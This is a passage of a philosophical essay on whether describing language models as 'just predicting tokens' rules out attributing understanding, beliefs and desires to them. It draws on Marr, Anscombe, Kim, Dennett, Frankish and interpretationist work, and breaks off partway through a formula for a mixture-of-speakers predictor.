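At the computational level, we ask what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. It adds, which suits shopping because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill, paying for them in two lots should come to the same total, and returning something should cancel its price. At the algorithmic level, we ask how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* notes that the numbers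 could be Arabic, binary or Roman, and each would need different steps. At the implementation level, the register is wires and transistors.

These descriptions explain different things. Arithmetic explains why the total stays the same if the cashier scans the goods in another order. If the register adds £1.47 and £2.38 and shows £3.75, the total is ten pence short because the register failed to carry. If the register stops working after a coffee spill, we need to look at the wires. Nobody would conclude from the wires that the register wasn't really adding.

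Marr (1982), in *Vision*, presents a formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip as three descriptions of essentially the same thing, because the retina and the chip both carry out roughly the operation that the formula defines. He thought the levels of description partly depend on one another, although he held that the theory of what a system computes is rather independent of its algorithm and hardware. Facts about a lower level can therefore sometimes count against a claim about a higher one. For example, if a chip is too slow to follow a proposed series of steps in the time available, it must be working some other way.

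Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* applies Marr's levels of analysis to language models. At the computational level they predict the next token, and at the implementation level they are transformers running on chips that multiply matrices. Researchers know much less about the algorithmic level, which covers the representations a model builds and what it does with them. Kelly compares calling a model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carves the valley it does. He thinks models reproduce patterns of reasoning without the links to evidence that would make them reasoners, and he does not argue that they understand.

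Kelly treats the computational level as settled, but it is also open to dispute, because after post-training the task might be better described as giving answers that people approve of. Lin adds that when a model runs in a loop with tools, next-token prediction can implement a policy, meaning a rule that selects actions based on what has happened so far.

### One action under several descriptions

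Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point about human action. In her book *Intention*, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump that fills a house's water supply. Somebody has poisoned the water, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Saying that he was just moving his arm would be a poor defence, because that doesn't rule out the poisoning. Millgram compares the man's actions to Russian dolls, one inside another.

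Whether a person acts intentionally depends on how the action is described. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus may intentionally strike a man and unintentionally strike his father with the same blow. Anscombe looks for the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking "Why?" in a particular sense. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a household's supply. He can say that he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and pumping because he is replenishing the supply. If he doesn't know about the poison, he can't go on to say that he is replenishing the supply because he is poisoning the household, and he poisons them unintentionally. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives another example, of a man who knows that he is sawing but not that his saw is squeaking.

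Anscombe's example supports the reply to "just", because it shows that several descriptions of one piece of behaviour can all be true. Suppose a chatbot produces a false answer and a user believes it. "It produced some tokens", "it gave a wrong answer" and "it misled the user" may all be true of the same output. But we can't tell from any of these descriptions whether the model intended anything, just as "he poisoned the household" may be true of a man who didn't know he was doing it. We could ask the chatbot "Why?", and it would probably give a fluent answer, but we would need some reason to think that the answer described what had led to the first output.

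### From "X" to "just X"

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defines the redescription fallacy more broadly than their later survey does. On this definition, critics commit the fallacy when they argue that a system can't model a mental capacity, such as reasoning, merely because we can also describe what it does in humbler, lower-level language, such as that of statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. To make the argument valid, the critic needs evidence that a system of this kind could not have the capacity however its parts were organised.

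If everything depends on how the parts are organised, we need a way to tell when a higher-level description is correct. Otherwise, anyone free to choose what a machine's bits stood for could claim that it was doing anything. In their survey, Millière and Buckner explain a test that researchers use for whether part of a network implements an algorithm. The network's internal states must match the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable would. In the cash register, for example, if an engineer forces the carry from the pence column to be 1 when it should be 0, the total should rise by ten pence. A higher-level description of a model can therefore turn out to be wrong. In real networks the match is usually only approximate, and sometimes a collection of rules of thumb describes the process better than a single algorithm does.

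Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call people who press the objection "Just an X" sceptics. They quote the writer Cal Newport, who says ChatGPT "just cranks out words one at a time", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who calls language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". The step from X to "just X" is invalid, since Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. Cappelen and Dever think the phrase is persuasive mainly as rhetoric, because it leads us to overlook whatever else is true of the system. We aren't persuaded that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, or that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil, because we are already sure that the bill is valuable and the painting is a work of art.

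The example of money also supports the sceptic a little. A perfect forgery would be made of the same linen and cotton as a genuine bill but would lack the right origin, so a description of the material doesn't establish whether a piece of paper is money.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful sceptic, who adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody knows how to establish this. They also argue that if "everything the system does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic is explaining understanding rather than denying it, and if it excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

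The dilemma leaves out an option. A sceptic could start with behaviour that both sides accept, such as a model producing a particular string after a particular question, and argue that prediction explains all such behaviour. She could then conclude that we have no need to suppose the model understands anything, without having assumed that it doesn't. We usually argue against ghosts in the same way. Whether her argument succeeds depends on how well prediction explains the behaviour.

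### Four ways to debunk

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine debunking explanations that appeal to causal history, either a model's training or the process that leads to a particular output. Some of these arguments aim to show that a mental state is superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour. Others aim to show that the causal history rules the mental state out. This gives four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with examples like these:

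| | The mental state is superfluous | The mental state is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Because of training | Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences. This fully explains why models produce such descriptions, so the descriptions are no evidence of experience. | Understanding comes only from a history of working out what other speakers mean, and models lack that history. |
| Because of mechanism or function | Successful next-token prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs. | Only something with a body can feel pain, and multiplying matrices is not a bodily process. |

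An argument that a mental state is superfluous succeeds only if the debunking explanation is incompatible with the mental one and is also the better explanation.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that lower-level and higher-level explanations often don't compete. We can explain why somebody left a party by what she wanted or by what happened in her nervous system, and most people accept both explanations. Next-token prediction also covers many different tasks. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be seen as an exercise in logic. A model may or may not have learned to get such cases right by reasoning, and either is compatible with the fact that it predicts tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues think the two kinds of explanation do compete when a model reports conscious experience, because training on people's reports plausibly gives a complete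 explanation of why it produces similar ones, whether or not it experiences anything.

If two explanations do compete, we should prefer the simpler one only if they are otherwise equally good. Debunkers usually claim that "it predicts tokens" is simpler, but it is a poor explanation of any particular answer because it would fit every other answer just as well. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, Sally hides a marble, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look. If a model passes because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability, but we can't tell from "it predicts tokens" how it will do on them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of patterns in the text that language models produce, similarly argues that next-token prediction doesn't explain its finding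 that three models with different training behaved differently, though it makes no claim that the models think.

A sceptic might answer that her explanation does predict something, namely that the model will fail if someone changes the wording slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns. They are right, and that hypothesis shows what a useful debunking explanation would look like. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on the boy refuses because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. Their mistake makes sense if they were matching a familiar riddle, but not if they had worked out how the characters were related.

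Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. So such a mistake doesn't prove that a system can never reason. But it does make superficial matching the better explanation of that answer, and a sceptic with enough such cases would have a serious argument.

The arguments in the right-hand column of the table don't depend on the word "just". Bender and Koller can agree that one system can have several correct descriptions and still hold that a history that lacks a necessary ingredient cannot produce understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues ask such sceptics to show both that models lack the ingredient and that understanding requires it. Both claims can be questioned, since post-training rewards answers that people prefer, which might teach a model something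 about its readers' states of mind, and cognitive scientists still disagree about which mental states require a body. These replies put the burden of proof on the sceptic, but they don't show that the ingredient is present or that understanding is possible without it.

Some sceptics accept that burden. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) compares standard definitions of reasoning with what transformers compute and argues that the two don't fit. It describes models as implicit Markov kernels, rules that give the probabilities of what comes next from the current state. Klein's *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) argues that human language processing needs formats with more structure than an ordered list, such as a branching graph, and that transformers support ordered lists at best. Klein says he is not entirely happy with the draft, and he deals only with very simple models.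 Millière and Buckner's survey also reports evidence that models are sensitive to the hierarchical structure of sentences. But arguments of this kind concern the algorithmic level, where they could establish a difference between models and people.

### Stopping at tokens, and brains as neurons

Klein nonetheless thinks that merely appealing to a lower-level description is "too cheap". One reason is that it leads to a regress. If doing linear algebra means that a model isn't reasoning, then running on logic gates means that it isn't doing linear algebra either. Someone who says that a model only predicts tokens has passed over several lower levels, and needs to explain why she stops at that one.

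It is reasonable to be more confident that a machine predicts text than that it understands text, because prediction is easier to check. We can compare its next-token predictions with real text, just as we can check whether it is multiplying matrices by giving it two matrices and comparing its output with the right answer. There is no comparable test for understanding, because people disagree about what would count as passing. But this doesn't show that prediction excludes understanding, and we need other arguments to settle the disagreement about what would count.

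Klein's other reason is that the same argument would apply to people, since all we are doing is "sloshing chemicals around". Grzankowski and colleagues say the debunker must either accept that explanations in terms of neurons debunk human thought, or explain why a low-level explanation competes with a mental one in machines but not in people.

A sceptic can reply that we have better evidence of thought in people than in language models. Each of us knows that she thinks, and other people have similar brains and behave in similar ways, so we have good reason to believe that neurons can be organised to produce thought. We have no such assurance about matrix multiplication. A model's fluency is also weaker evidence of understanding than a stranger's, because the model learned from text written by people who understood it. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they rest on what we know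 about people and the history of the models, not on the fact that models have a low-level description.

### Whether the lower level does all the work

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument that threatens the whole approach. Suppose that Maria reaches for a glass because she wants some water. According to the causal exclusion argument:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so events in Maria's nervous system are enough to make her arm move.
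2. Her desire is not identical to any physical state of her brain.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two assassins firing at the same moment.
4. So her desire does not cause her arm to move.

If this is right, then "she wanted some water" could be true of Maria even though her wanting it made no difference to what she did. A sceptic might likewise argue that the voltages are enough to produce a language model's output, so even if the model understood the question, its understanding would have no effect on it.

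Applied to machines, however, the argument excludes too much. It would also exclude next-token prediction, because the voltages in the circuits are enough to produce the output. Kim denied that his argument deprived every large-scale thing of causal power, but he aimed it at states that are realised by a lower-level state of the same system, and a computation seems to be related to its circuits in that way. If prediction avoids exclusion because it is nothing over and above what the circuits are doing, understanding might avoid it for the same reason. Kim thought that beliefs and intentions probably did, because we can define them by their causal roles and identify each instance with whatever physical state plays the role. His serious doubts were about the felt quality of experience.

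Others reject the third premise. A desire and the brain state that realises it are not independent in the way two assassins are, so it is no strange coincidence if both are sufficient for the same effect. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many philosophers would sooner accept this sort of double causation than deny that mental states have effects. They quote Jerry Fodor, who wrote that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting is not literally responsible for his reaching.

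Stephen Yablo offered a further reason to doubt that the lower level always gives the best account of a cause. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so it is more informative to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Similarly, many different patterns of voltage might lead a model to the answer "35". They might all carry out a multiplication, or they might have nothing in common except the answer.

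### Where "just" is correct

Ned Block's lookup-table machine replies by finding an entry in a database that its programmers filled with sensible conversations. The programmers did all the thinking in advance, and most philosophers agree with Block that the machine has no intelligence of its own. Its entries for 7 × 5 and 7 × 6 are separate, so somebody could change one without affecting the other, and no step corresponds to multiplying. Calculating and looking things up are competing explanations of how the machine gets its answers, so it is correct to say that it is just looking things up and not calculating.

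Nobody could build a lookup table that stored a reply for every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations to store, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Millière and Buckner (2024) say that language models have between 10^10 and 10^12 adjustable parameters, so a model can contain only a tiny part of the table and has to produce most of its replies in some other way. They still recommend treating the lookup table as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only on evidence, because networks can memorise so much. In one experiment, networks learned the labels of a vast number of items even though researchers had assigned the labels at random, which left no rule to learn.

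ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is a real example. It imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and rearranging what the user had typed. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long she had been unhappy. Its rules fully explain that reply, and they also predict that it could ask someone who typed "I am a grapefruit" how long she had been a grapefruit. So the debunking explanation meets both of Grzankowski and colleagues' conditions. It competes with the idea that ELIZA understood unhappiness, because the program handles the word as a string to copy, and it is better because it predicts the absurd replies as well as the sensible ones.

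A reader of Nardo's essay describes a simpler program, which prints a scream and a plea for the pain to stop whenever somebody presses a button. Those words would be good evidence of pain if they came from a person, but here they are evidence only that somebody pressed the button. We know this because we can read the few lines of code that print them. The reader admits being slightly less confident about large machine-learning models, whose workings nobody can read in this way.

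A brain is just neurons, and a low-level description doesn't exclude a high-level one. Someone could use these points to defend the claim that the button feels pain, but neither gives us any reason to believe it. Likewise, a language model might understand what it writes even though it predicts tokens, but this argument can't show that any system does understand, because it applies equally to systems that understand nothing.

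Grzankowski and colleagues also offer positive evidence. They suggest that people's readiness to credit chatbots with beliefs and desires is evidence that chatbots have them, at least if a belief is just an internal state with the right content and effects. They accept that further evidence can overturn this presumption, as it does for ELIZA, a simple chatbot that people also readily confided in. The value of the presumption for a language model therefore depends on what researchers learn about how the model produces its answers.

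## The view that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour

Some philosophers think we can tell whether a system has beliefs without knowing much about what happens inside it. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as writing that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if this view is correct.

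Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, contrasts "deep" and "shallow" theories of belief. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and that the system can use in reasoning. On a shallow theory such as interpretationism, having a belief is like being conscientious. Something in a conscientious person's brain must explain her behaviour, but we can call her conscientious without knowing what it is. Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

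Some reasons to accept the view have nothing to do with machines. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that ancient people correctly attributed beliefs to one another despite being wrong about human biology. And if we met aliens who behaved much as we do, we could plausibly credit them with beliefs even if their insides were nothing like ours.

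### Three stances

Daniel Dennett, whose version Frankish follows, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven even if we don't know how it is built. From the intentional stance, we attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predict that it will act rationally on them. We expect a thirsty animal that can see a pool to go and drink, unless it has also seen a predator there.

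Someone playing against a chess computer has a better chance of predicting its next move if she assumes that it wants to take her bishop and believes she won't give up her queen for its knight. She can't work out the move from the currents in its circuits, or from knowing only that engineers built it to play chess. Dennett holds that if attributing beliefs and desires in this way reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system has those beliefs and desires.

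Dennett even thinks it can be useful to say that a thermostat wants to keep something in a certain state and acts when it believes the state is wrong. But he warns against attributing more than the behaviour supports. A thermostat would switch the same way if somebody connected it to a fish tank, so it has no beliefs about rooms or boilers. At most it believes that something is in the wrong state. Dennett also says we should take the intentional stance only if it gives us predictive power we couldn't feasibly get otherwise. The thermostat barely qualifies by that rule, because anyone who knows what it is for can predict it just as well from the design stance.

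### Many beliefs

Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, by asking it about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. One reply was that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and whether the town had any emotional significance for Balzac. He also asked where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go if she wants to see the town where her favourite author married. The answers were all consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv.

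Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. From the design stance, we can predict only that it will give suitable replies. We could predict the same of a chatbot that spoke a language we didn't know, without having any idea what it would say. We can't predict ChatGPT's exact words from the intentional stance, just as we can't predict the animal's exact route to the pool. Frankish concludes that the model has this belief and millions of others.

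He calls this a little informal experiment, and in another trial ChatGPT answered that Balzac married in Paris. Smolin and Wilder tested the idea much more thoroughly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game about hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out.

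Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) and β > 0

So the chance of a "yes" can only rise as z rises. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

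Some questions also included the stakes. If missing a case is r times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when r × p is greater than 1 − p, which means the probability p is above 1 ÷ (r + 1). With r = 2, the threshold is 33%. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice in three ways: as a threshold, as a pair of penalties and as a bet. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet. The strongest models largely avoided this inconsistency and came closest to the thresholds in their instructions.

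A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the stated threshold would pass this test perfectly, but few people would say that it believed anything. The spreadsheet couldn't play Werewolf, though. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder could fit their equation to data from two of the areas and still predict decisions in the third. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and deny that the models have beliefs. An interpretationist can't easily do that, at least for the kinds of decision Smolin and Wilder tested.

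### One desire

Beliefs alone don't explain why a system does anything. People usually talk because they want to inform, warn or persuade somebody. Frankish argues that language models have no such communicative desires:

1. The intentional stance tells us to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs.
2. People have needs because they are living things that must sustain themselves and reproduce, and they have communicative desires because they depend on one another's cooperation.
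3. A language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone.
4. So we have no reason to attribute communicative desires to it.

Frankish offers this as a default position, which strong arguments could overturn. It leaves him with a puzzle, because a model then seems to have no reason to produce any sentences. A chess computer has no needs either, and it doesn't play for fun. Frankish thinks the simplest desire to attribute to it is a desire to play chess. He suggests that a language model likewise wants to play what he calls the chat game.

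The chat game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must reply in ways that would be cooperative in a human conversation. Frankish takes his standard of cooperation from Grice, so the replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A prompt can change the rules, for example by asking for a story, which need not be true. On this account, ChatGPT answered "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a good move, partly because it believed that Balzac married there. But it wasn't telling Frankish anything, just as a chess computer doesn't threaten its opponent when it attacks her queen. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

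Frankish admits that if we had only people's words to go on, the simplest interpretation could be that they too are only playing the chat game. But people's words are connected to the rest of what they do. For example, someone who asks where the kitchen is usually goes there.

One could instead say that a model wants to predict the next word, since engineers train it to predict text. Frankish doesn't rule this out, because he thinks a system's behaviour can contain several real patterns at once, but he objects that the attribution would hardly help us predict anything. To predict the answer about Sally, we would have to attribute to ChatGPT detailed beliefs about which words tend to follow that conversation, and we have no practical way of working out what those beliefs are. It is far easier to attribute a desire to play the chat game and a belief about Balzac's wedding.

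This seems right about sequences of words, but a defender of the prediction hypothesis could attribute a simpler belief, that a well-informed person would answer "Berdychiv". The two hypotheses would then imply the same answer about Balzac, but different answers to questions that people often get wrong. If someone asks how much of our brains we use, a system that wants to predict what people write might well answer "ten percent", whereas a good player of the chat game should say that this is a myth. Post-training pushes models towards the second answer, so the chat game is probably the better description of a chatbot, though not necessarily of a model that has only been pretrained.

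Goldstein and Lederman take up the same question in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder quote their statement of interpretationism, the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". On this view, ChatGPT wants whatever we must attribute to it, along with suitable beliefs, to predict what it does. The condition doesn't mention needs, so if "it wants to help the user" predicts ChatGPT's behaviour well enough, then it wants to help the user, even if helping does it no good.

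It is hard to find an ordinary chat in which a system that wanted to help would behave differently from one that only wanted to reply as a helpful speaker would. Frankish's case for describing the system as playing the chat game therefore depends on that description being simpler, since both descriptions fit the behaviour about equally well.

### Models that complete tasks

Frankish was writing about chatbots, which only produce text for someone to read. An agent can also act. To repair a program, for example, it might run the program's tests, read an error message, change a line of code and run the tests again. We can predict much of this by supposing that it wants the tests to pass. If we suppose instead that it wants to play the chat game, we can predict the same steps only by adding that repairing the program is the right move in that game.

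Frankish allows a model to have further desires that serve its desire to play, so he could add that. But a plumber who works only for the money still wants to fix the boiler, and we can use that desire to predict what she will do next. If an agent can acquire a desire for each task it takes on, saying that it has only one desire leaves out most of what we need to know.

Agents also pose a problem for the argument about communication. Suppose an agent can't find a password it needs and asks the user for it. If it wants to find out the password, we should expect it not to ask when the password is in a file it has already read, to ask again if the user misunderstands, and to use the answer when it comes. Frankish attributes richer desires to people because their words and actions fit together in this way. An agent that behaved like this would have a communicative desire by his own standard,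 even though it has no biological needs. His argument from needs already faced a difficulty, because he attributes a desire to play to the chess computer without identifying any need that playing would meet.

Frankish makes a similar point about reasoning. A person who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, won't eat the crackers. He thinks that language models only rearrange such sentences and don't use them for anything else. This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but an agent that writes that its software is out of date and then installs the new version has used what it wrote to decide what to do.

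A defender of Frankish might reply that the agent gets its aims from the user and will drop them as soon as the instructions change. Its only lasting desire would be something like a desire to do what the text requires. To test this, researchers would have to look for aims that agents keep across tasks and instructions. Asking models what they prefer is not enough. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, for instance, examines whether the outcomes that models say they prefer also work as incentives.

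### Libraries and librarians

Anyone who denies that models have beliefs and desires needs another explanation of the models' behaviour. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that a language model is a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. On this view, it passes on what people have written and has no views of its own. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view "bibliotechnism". They first defend it against the obvious objection that libraries don't write new sentences.

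Their defence begins with photocopies. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to copy it. The copied word has what Lederman and Mahowald call derivative meaning, which it inherits from a word that a person wrote. They then consider programs that copy less and less exactly:

- One program picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing. Nothing has joined the words together except luck, as when wind blows sand into the shape of a sentence.
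- Another program takes a sentence and replaces each name with a different one. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program has kept the structure of the original.
- A language model keeps something more general, the property of being intelligible. If engineers train it on text that people can understand, it produces text that people can understand, and if they trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

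So a model's new sentences can be meaningful in roughly the way a photocopy is. This helps the library view considerably, but only if the words already had a meaning for the model to copy.

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who became increasingly paranoid during the French Revolution, was involved with the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. The picture drawn in keyboard characters, mentioned earlier, is an even harder case, because the model has only just created the parts it names. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

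A defender of the library view could look for human intentions somewhere other than in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

| Whose intentions | How they might give the new name a reference | Lederman and Mahowald's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers in post-training | Their ratings bring the model's use of words into line with human goals. | Models without this training also write meaningful text and could probably do the task well enough. |
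| The model's builders | Whoever makes a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings nobody has thought of. | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. |
| The user | She intends the name to refer to whatever the text describes. | A program that writes random prompts could produce the same request by chance. |
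| The reader | Words mean what a reader could come to know from them. | If a frog evolved to croak "rain" only on nights before rain, its croak would count as an English word. |

These replies depend on intuitions about some strange cases, and not everyone shares those intuitions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends derivative reference by appealing to design intention, as in the second row. People sometimes let a maker's purpose determine what a mark means, so the example of the two teams is not decisive.

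On Kripke's account, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. A model with intentions could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That evidence is only as strong as the impression that "Marion Starlight" really refers to someone. They have some sympathy for a defender of the library view who accepts that a model's old words are meaningful but denies that its invented names are.

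### Is the view too generous?

The view that beliefs and desires are whatever explains behaviour may seem to imply that apples have desires, since ancient thinkers explained a falling apple by its desire to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a good explanation must do well enough on three criteria taken together: its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out. The apple's desire fails because we can't say when the apple wants to fall except by watching it. A friend's desire for coffee does much better, since we can predict that she won't want another cup after drinking several but may want one tomorrow.

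The same criteria exclude ELIZA, even if it fools someone for an hour, because its simple rules also predict its mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald think modern models are different. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history, it might add that Lu teaches students and reads French. The full explanation involves the training data and a vast number of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. It is much easier to predict the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a history professor. Even a false answer can fit the pattern. If a model makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

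Lederman and Mahowald also require little for a system to have beliefs. They note that on many philosophical views fish and spiders have beliefs and desires, and they don't claim that models are conscious or intelligent. Anyone who finds even this too generous can use Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for a state that meets the interpretationist's condition, which leaves open whether it is a real belief and wouldn't change the predictions.

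### Does it matter how the behaviour is produced?

Many people feel that two systems could behave alike even though only one of them had beliefs. The usual example is Block's lookup-table machine, which a consistent interpretationist may have to say has beliefs. Actual models are an easier case for interpretationists, because superficial matching eventually shows in their behaviour, as it did with the altered surgeon riddle.

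Lederman and Mahowald don't expect research into the insides of models to undermine the case that models have beliefs, just as neuroscience hasn't shown that people lack them. But their own treatment of ELIZA suggests that such research could. If researchers found a short set of rules that predicted a model's answers, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it did, the model wouldn't count as having beliefs by the criteria they apply to ELIZA.

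Other philosophers want evidence of both internal representations and dispositions to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for both, and argue that models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. But it is hard to identify a belief inside a system without considering what the system does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses a method that classifies an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by the functions it performs, and argues that such methods need to be grounded in behaviour.

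Interpretationists also have to decide which system they are interpreting. Frankish assumes it is a copy of the model running on a server, but mentions that it might instead be something that lasts only as long as a single chat. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked each model repeatedly for a probability after each piece of its reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. The same weights can therefore support different beliefs in different conversations.

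## The view that the intentions belong to a predicted character

If the same weights can support different beliefs in different conversations, it may be a mistake to ask what the model itself believes or wants. Some writers think that a language model predicts what a particular speaker would write next, and that any beliefs and intentions in the text are that speaker's. On this view, when a chatbot writes "I'd like to help you with that", the helpful assistant character wants to help, whether or not the model wants anything.

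### Simulators, role play and agent models

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, a writer using the name Janus published the essay *Simulators*. Janus calls a language model a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises the essay, Janus argued that language models don't fit any of the three kinds of AI that earlier writers had expected: agents that pursue a goal unaided, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions.

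The essay compares a model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and nobody concludes from the failure that the laws of physics don't know the course material. Likewise, one model can produce a careful doctor after one prompt and a quack after another, so neither character tells us what the model believes. Janus also sees no need to assume an agent behind the characters. We could describe physics as an agent that wants the universe to develop correctly, but doing so would explain nothing. Janus differs on this from Frankish, who attributes to the model a single desire to play the chat game.

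Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a similar account in 2023 in terms of role play. This lets us say that a chatbot is playing a character who lies, without saying that the model is lying.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turned the idea into two testable claims. The first is that a model, while predicting text, sometimes forms rough and partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. The second is that these representations influence the model's output in the way that a writer's state of mind influences what she writes.

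Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Some authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and a third group believes both sets, including the statements that contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without author labels. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but anyone who can tell from an article's first few statements what kind of author wrote it can predict the rest much better.

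The model apparently learned to do this. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted an author who believed A, 33% fitted one who believed B, and only the third kind of author could have written the rest. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. Andreas then started the model in the average state it had been in for A-type articles, and it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. He says the model as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intentions, since it doesn't keep the same beliefs from one article to the next. But in the right state it acts like an author who has such beliefs.

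Andreas also describes an experiment in which full-size models answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. So the models could already produce some of the true answers, and whether they did depended on what sort of person seemed to be speaking.

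### A weighted mixture of speakers

The comments under *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* include a formula for a predictor of this kind. Slightly rearranged, it is

P(next | text) = Σₛ wₛ × Pₛ(next | text)

Here s stands for a possible speaker, and Pₛ(next | text) is the probability that this speaker would continue the text in a particular way. The weight wₛ is the probability that s is the one speaking, given the text so far. It comes from Bayes' rule:

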